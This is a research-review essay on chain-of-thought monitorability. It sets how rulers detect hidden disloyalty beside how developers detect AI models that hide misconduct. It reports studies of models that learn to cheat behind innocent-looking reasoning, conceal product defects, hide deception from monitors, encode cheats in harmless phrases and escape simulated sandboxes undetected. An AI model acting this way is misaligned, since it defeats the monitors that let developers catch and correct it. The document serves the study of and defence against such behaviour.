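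Old colleagues, personnel files and minutes of past meetings can hold an official to his earlier conduct by making a sudden change of views conspicuous. A KL penalty has a somewhat similar effect, since it penalizes a model for departing from its reference. But these checks help only if the earlier conduct was sincere. An official who has always flattered the ruler can go on doing so without departing from his record. A purge may also weaken the checks on officials by removing the colleagues who would have noticed a change.

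## How to tell removed misconduct from hidden misconduct

When a detector stops flagging anyone, running it again can't show a ruler or developer whether the misconduct is gone, deterred or hidden. Other evidence can distinguish these possibilities because each would produce different results.

| Evidence | If misconduct is gone | If fear is holding it back | If it continues in hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
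| Direct count of misconduct | None | None | Some |
| Held-out detector | Only false alarms | Only false alarms, unless it picks up intentions | More flags than false alarms can explain |
| Lower alarm threshold | More false alarms | Mostly more false alarms | Some of the new flags are correct, if the hiding is imperfect |
| No more penalty for getting caught | No change | Misconduct returns | Misconduct becomes more open |
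| Records and testimony from after the regime or training run | Nothing new | Wishes nobody acted on | Past misconduct |

### What rulers and developers can check

A direct count of misconduct is the best evidence because it doesn't depend on what anyone says or thinks. Developers can build tasks in which cheating leaves a trace, as OpenAI did when it undid a model's changes to the tests. They can also have people check a random sample of ordinary work. If reviewers check 300 cases and find no misconduct, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time. This assumes the reviewers can recognise misconduct.

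A ruler can detect some disloyalty by counting missing money or ignored orders. But the act he fears most is a coup, and he can't wait for one to learn who is disloyal, because a single coup may end his rule. He can set a trap instead. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police ran a fake monarchist underground, called the Trust, and caught real opponents who contacted it. A trap can catch even a skilled liar, because he thinks he is among friends. But it can also tempt people who would never have plotted on their own.

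A held-out detector, which played no part in the purge or the training, is open to both. It also allows an estimate of how much misconduct remains:

share of cases that are misconduct = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the held-out detector flags 60% of misconduct and 5% of innocent cases. If it flags 10.5% of a model's answers, the formula gives a misconduct rate of 5.5 ÷ 55, or 10%. But this estimate depends on the detector also flagging 60% of the misconduct that survived training, which may be the kind that detectors find hardest to catch. If the true rate is 10% but the detector catches only 20% of that misconduct, it will flag 6.5% of answers, and the formula will give less than 3%.

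A ruler's held-out detector might be an inspector from another province or a survey that protects people's anonymity, like the list experiments in China. If the ruler starts using a secret check to choose whom to purge, officials will learn about it and prepare, much as a model can learn to satisfy a probe once the probe affects its reward.

Lowering the alarm threshold would have exposed many of the lies in FAR.AI's experiment, and a developer can do this with much less harm than a ruler can. In Fienberg's example of spy screening, moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one catches six more spies but also flags 1,550 more loyal employees. A developer can have another AI model read all the extra cases, but a ruler who arrests everyone the check flags punishes about 260 loyal people for each extra spy caught.

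A developer can also copy a model, stop penalising the copy for cheating and see whether it cheats again. If cheating comes back much faster than it first appeared in the original model, training had probably suppressed it without removing it. A ruler has no copy of his country to test, so if he lifts the threat of punishment to see who objects, he may set off a cascade of protest like those of 1989.

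The last kind of evidence comes too late for a ruler. Historians may get the archives and memoirs, but even they may be unable to settle what someone like Khrushchev believed 20 years earlier. Training runs, however, end all the time, and afterwards the developer still has saved copies of the model and transcripts to search again when better monitors exist.

### Probing a model after its reasoning looks innocent

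*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) tested whether a probe still works once a model has learned to fool a monitor that reads its reasoning. The researchers rewarded openly available models for completing tasks and for satisfying the monitor, much as OpenAI had done with its own model. They used short Python problems that a model could solve honestly and a second setting, called Largest Island, that rewarded only cheating.

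The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while they continued to cheat, but a linear probe that read their activations during that reasoning still detected a high proportion of the cheating. In the study, cheating also weakened the relationship between a model's activations while it reasoned and its activations while it answered. That weaker relationship might itself be a useful warning sign.

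This is good evidence that the information remained in the activations after it had gone from the text, but weaker evidence that developers could rely on the probe in practice. A probe can have high recall and still raise many false alarms. Developers also have to fit it on known examples of cheating, which are easy to collect in a task built for the purpose but hard to collect for misconduct that nobody has thought of. And training did not reward these models for fooling the probe. When Wong and colleagues made a probe part of the reward, their model's activations eventually shifted away from what the probe detected.

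The island task also can't show how often a penalty makes a model honest, because an honest model would have earned nothing there.

### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

A developer can only measure how much a monitor misses by testing it on cases where the truth is known. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations across 24 environments that provide such cases in three ways.

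- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the hint changed its answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which one the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use something that can be measured in the result, such as whether the code cheats, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

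Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though they scored very low for monitorability on one test of sycophancy. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor than shorter reasoning. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation, or the slight loss of ability, a "monitorability tax".

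To check that the evaluations could detect concealment, the researchers needed models they knew were concealing something. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that the evaluations caught simple models deliberately trained to obfuscate their reasoning. This check was necessary, but passing it doesn't show that the evaluations would catch a more capable model that learned subtler habits over a much longer training run.

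In one experiment in the study, which resembled an interrogation, the researchers asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". The monitor did better when it could read the reasoning the model wrote before replying, and better still when the researchers asked repeatedly. It improved less when it saw only the replies. The models were apparently less candid in their replies than in their reasoning. These results are preliminary, and they would be of little use for a model that had learned to keep evidence of misconduct out of its reasoning.

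The evaluations have two weaknesses. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an answer that changes after a hint may have changed by chance, and the evaluation then wrongly penalizes the monitor for missing the hint's influence. When OpenAI made most of the tests public, Guan, Wang and colleagues added a filter to make the results more robust to such noise (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that as models misbehave less in tests, there are fewer cases of misconduct on which to measure a monitor. Tests of ordinary reasoning still work, but OpenAI doesn't know how well they predict whether a monitor would catch real misconduct.

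### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) went beyond measurement in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They tried to restore openness in models that had lost it by rewarding a model when its reasoning was informative about its output. This training used no monitor and no examples of misconduct.

The method has a model answer the same question several times. For each answer, it compares two probabilities: how likely the model is to give that answer after the reasoning that actually came before it, and how likely it is on average after the reasoning from all the attempts. The reward is:

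(log of the first probability − log of the second) ÷ length of the answer

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and one answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 10% after the reasoning from each of the other seven. The average across all eight is 18.75%, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.80 ÷ 0.1875), or about 1.45. If the answer is equally likely after any of the eight, the reward is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help predict what the model will do. A model that writes the same bland paragraph before both honest code and a cheat therefore gets no reward for that paragraph.

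A model could in principle earn this reward by inventing a private code in which a harmless phrase signals a cheat. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrated the reward on the least informative three quarters of the attempts, so the model couldn't raise its average by improving reasoning that was already clear.

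They tried this on two models. One was a coding model that had learned to cheat while fooling a monitor. The other was a customer-service model, built with a method from Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, that had been trained on invented documents to conceal product defects and to believe that a monitor was reading its reasoning. The figures below for unflagged misconduct come from multiplying the study's averages.

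| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Customer service, before | Customer service, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, or denies a defect | 86% | 27% | 56% | 25% |
| Share of that misconduct flagged | 1% | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Unflagged misconduct, as a share of answers | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |
| Solves the problem honestly, or discloses the defect | 11% | 49% | 17% | 75% |

Except for the share flagged, the customer-service percentages cover only conversations about defective products. In the coding task, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on private codes, the coding model cheated even less, in 11% of answers. But it solved only 21% of problems honestly, and the monitor flagged a fifth of its innocent answers.

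A monitor can start working again because the model now admits to cheating or because it has stopped cheating. Anwar and colleagues call the first revelation and the second replacement. To tell them apart in the coding task, they swapped reasoning between the original model and the retrained one. Most of the gain in honest solutions came from the new reasoning, which the original model could already turn into correct code. The retrained model had therefore mainly gone back to solving problems. The rise in flagged cheating suggests some revelation too, though the monitor still missed almost two thirds of the remaining cheating.

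The extra training also partly reversed a loss of monitorability unrelated to misconduct. The researchers trained a model to reason more briefly, which saves money but leaves a monitor with less to read. On a set of science questions, the extra training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24%. In undamaged models, it made unsafe answers easier to predict, both for monitors that read the reasoning and for a probe.

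These results are promising for a method that gives the model no particular monitor to fool. However, the recovery figures all come from models that researchers had deliberately impaired, and the study did not test whether a repaired model would stay open under further training that gave it a reason to hide. Anwar and colleagues had also shown earlier that informative reasoning is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, since a monitor may miss the information.

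### Protected dissent

Some governments have tried to make it safe for officials to speak candidly. Since 1971 the US State Department has had a Dissent Channel, through which diplomats can send objections to senior officials, and its rules forbid reprisals. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, and members of his staff used it to protest against their government's silence over the Pakistani army's killings in East Pakistan, and Blood soon lost his post.

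Protection like this works only if officials believe in it, and one case like Blood's can badly weaken that belief despite written policy. Chinese intellectuals must have learned the same distrust in a far more brutal way from the Hundred Flowers campaign. A developer doesn't have this problem in training, because rewards change a model's weights regardless of trust.

Even a trusted channel for criticism probably attracts loyal critics more than secret enemies, because an official who wants the ruler gone has no reason to say so there. The ruler therefore can't use the channel to find out who is hiding disloyalty, but it can help him avoid mistaking criticism for disloyalty. He then removes fewer loyal officials, which makes it harder for dissemblers to become a larger share of those who remain.

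A few rulers are said to have gone further and rewarded people for admitting disloyalty. Emperor Taizong, who took the Chinese throne in 626 after killing two of his brothers, employed Wei Zheng, a minister who had urged one of those brothers to move against him first. According to the traditional histories, Wei admitted this when Taizong confronted him, and went on to criticise the emperor to his face for years. Court historians had good reason to make Taizong look magnanimous, so they may have embellished the story.

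The closest match to rewarding informative reasoning would be to judge an official by whether the reasons he gives in advance predict what he then does. A governor who writes that he will delay a tax because the harvest failed, and then delays it, would be rated higher than one who praises the tax and quietly fails to collect it. But this works only if the ruler can already measure what the governor does and can tolerate hearing his reasons.

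### Models that are harder to monitor without any penalty

A model that leaves out some of its reasoning may have nothing to hide, because it may be able to solve the problem without writing every step. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this ability improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Because models were also gaining control over what they write, the researchers expected that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more intelligent.

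The pattern extends beyond one experiment. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered evidence that models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) consistently do more without written reasoning. draganover adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, reportedly has a looped design, one of the architectural changes that can strengthen this ability. In its report on Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

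AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the findings below, and some of the figures come from a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

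AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

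These tests measure what models can do when asked. According to 凤凰网, AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. In September, *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raised the possibility that a model can also become harder to monitor while its behaviour improves.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had more encouraging results in March 2026. It tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The models complied 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the rate only slightly. Longer reasoning lowered it, and so did reinforcement learning, which cut one small model's rate more than tenfold during training on maths.

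The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase such control. The two findings are compatible, since the March result on training came from one small model and the effect may depend on what a model trains on. The models had also changed by December. But the March test did not measure whether a model could solve a task without writing anything down, and a model that can do this doesn't need to control its reasoning to leave something out of it. OpenAI said at the time that low control did not guarantee that monitoring would work.

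A model's control over its reasoning seems to affect how well it can hide misconduct. In work by Haskins and colleagues, models that had learned from documents that a monitor was reading their reasoning began to hide deception from the monitor. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate of undetected deception rose from 1.7% to 25.7%. Across eight models, those with more control over their reasoning hid deception more successfully (correlation 0.80). The effect was weaker on a harder task, stealing login details, for which the models relied more on their written reasoning.

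### Why a comparison model is necessary

If a model becomes harder to monitor after training against a detector, something other than the detector may be the cause. Yan and Hewitt found that a badly chosen reward can be enough to make a model harder to monitor, and they list reasoning that never appears as text as another possible cause.

Suppose a model's monitorability score falls from 0.80 to 0.60 during training against a monitor, while a copy trained on the same tasks without the monitor falls from 0.80 to 0.65. The monitor then accounts for 0.05 of the drop, and the rest of the training accounts for 0.15.

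The comparison can also make the detector look worse. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, possibly because the model's reasoning becomes narrower and more predictable. The gain was negligible when the tasks were too hard. If the copy in the example had risen to 0.85, the monitor would have accounted for a loss of 0.25, more than the whole visible drop.

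The two copies have to match in everything except the detector's effect on the reward. They need the same tasks, length limits and amount of training. Given the work of Haskins and colleagues, it also seems wise to give them the same reading material about monitors. Each condition needs more than one copy, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently, as Zhou and Tao's did.

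Another clue is which steps have disappeared from a model's reasoning. If the model is doing more of its work internally, ordinary steps should disappear along with the incriminating ones. If training against a monitor taught it to hide misconduct, mentions of cheating should fall faster than mentions of, say, which theorem it used. OpenAI's evaluations include both kinds of case, so developers could make this comparison now. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because penalizing one kind of content could make a model terse about everything.

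A company is unlikely to train its largest model twice to find out how a monitor affected it, but it could briefly continue training from copies saved at several points, with and without the monitor. These short runs might miss damage that takes longer to appear, as the hidden cheating did in OpenAI's experiment, but the company would still learn more from them than from a single before-and-after score.
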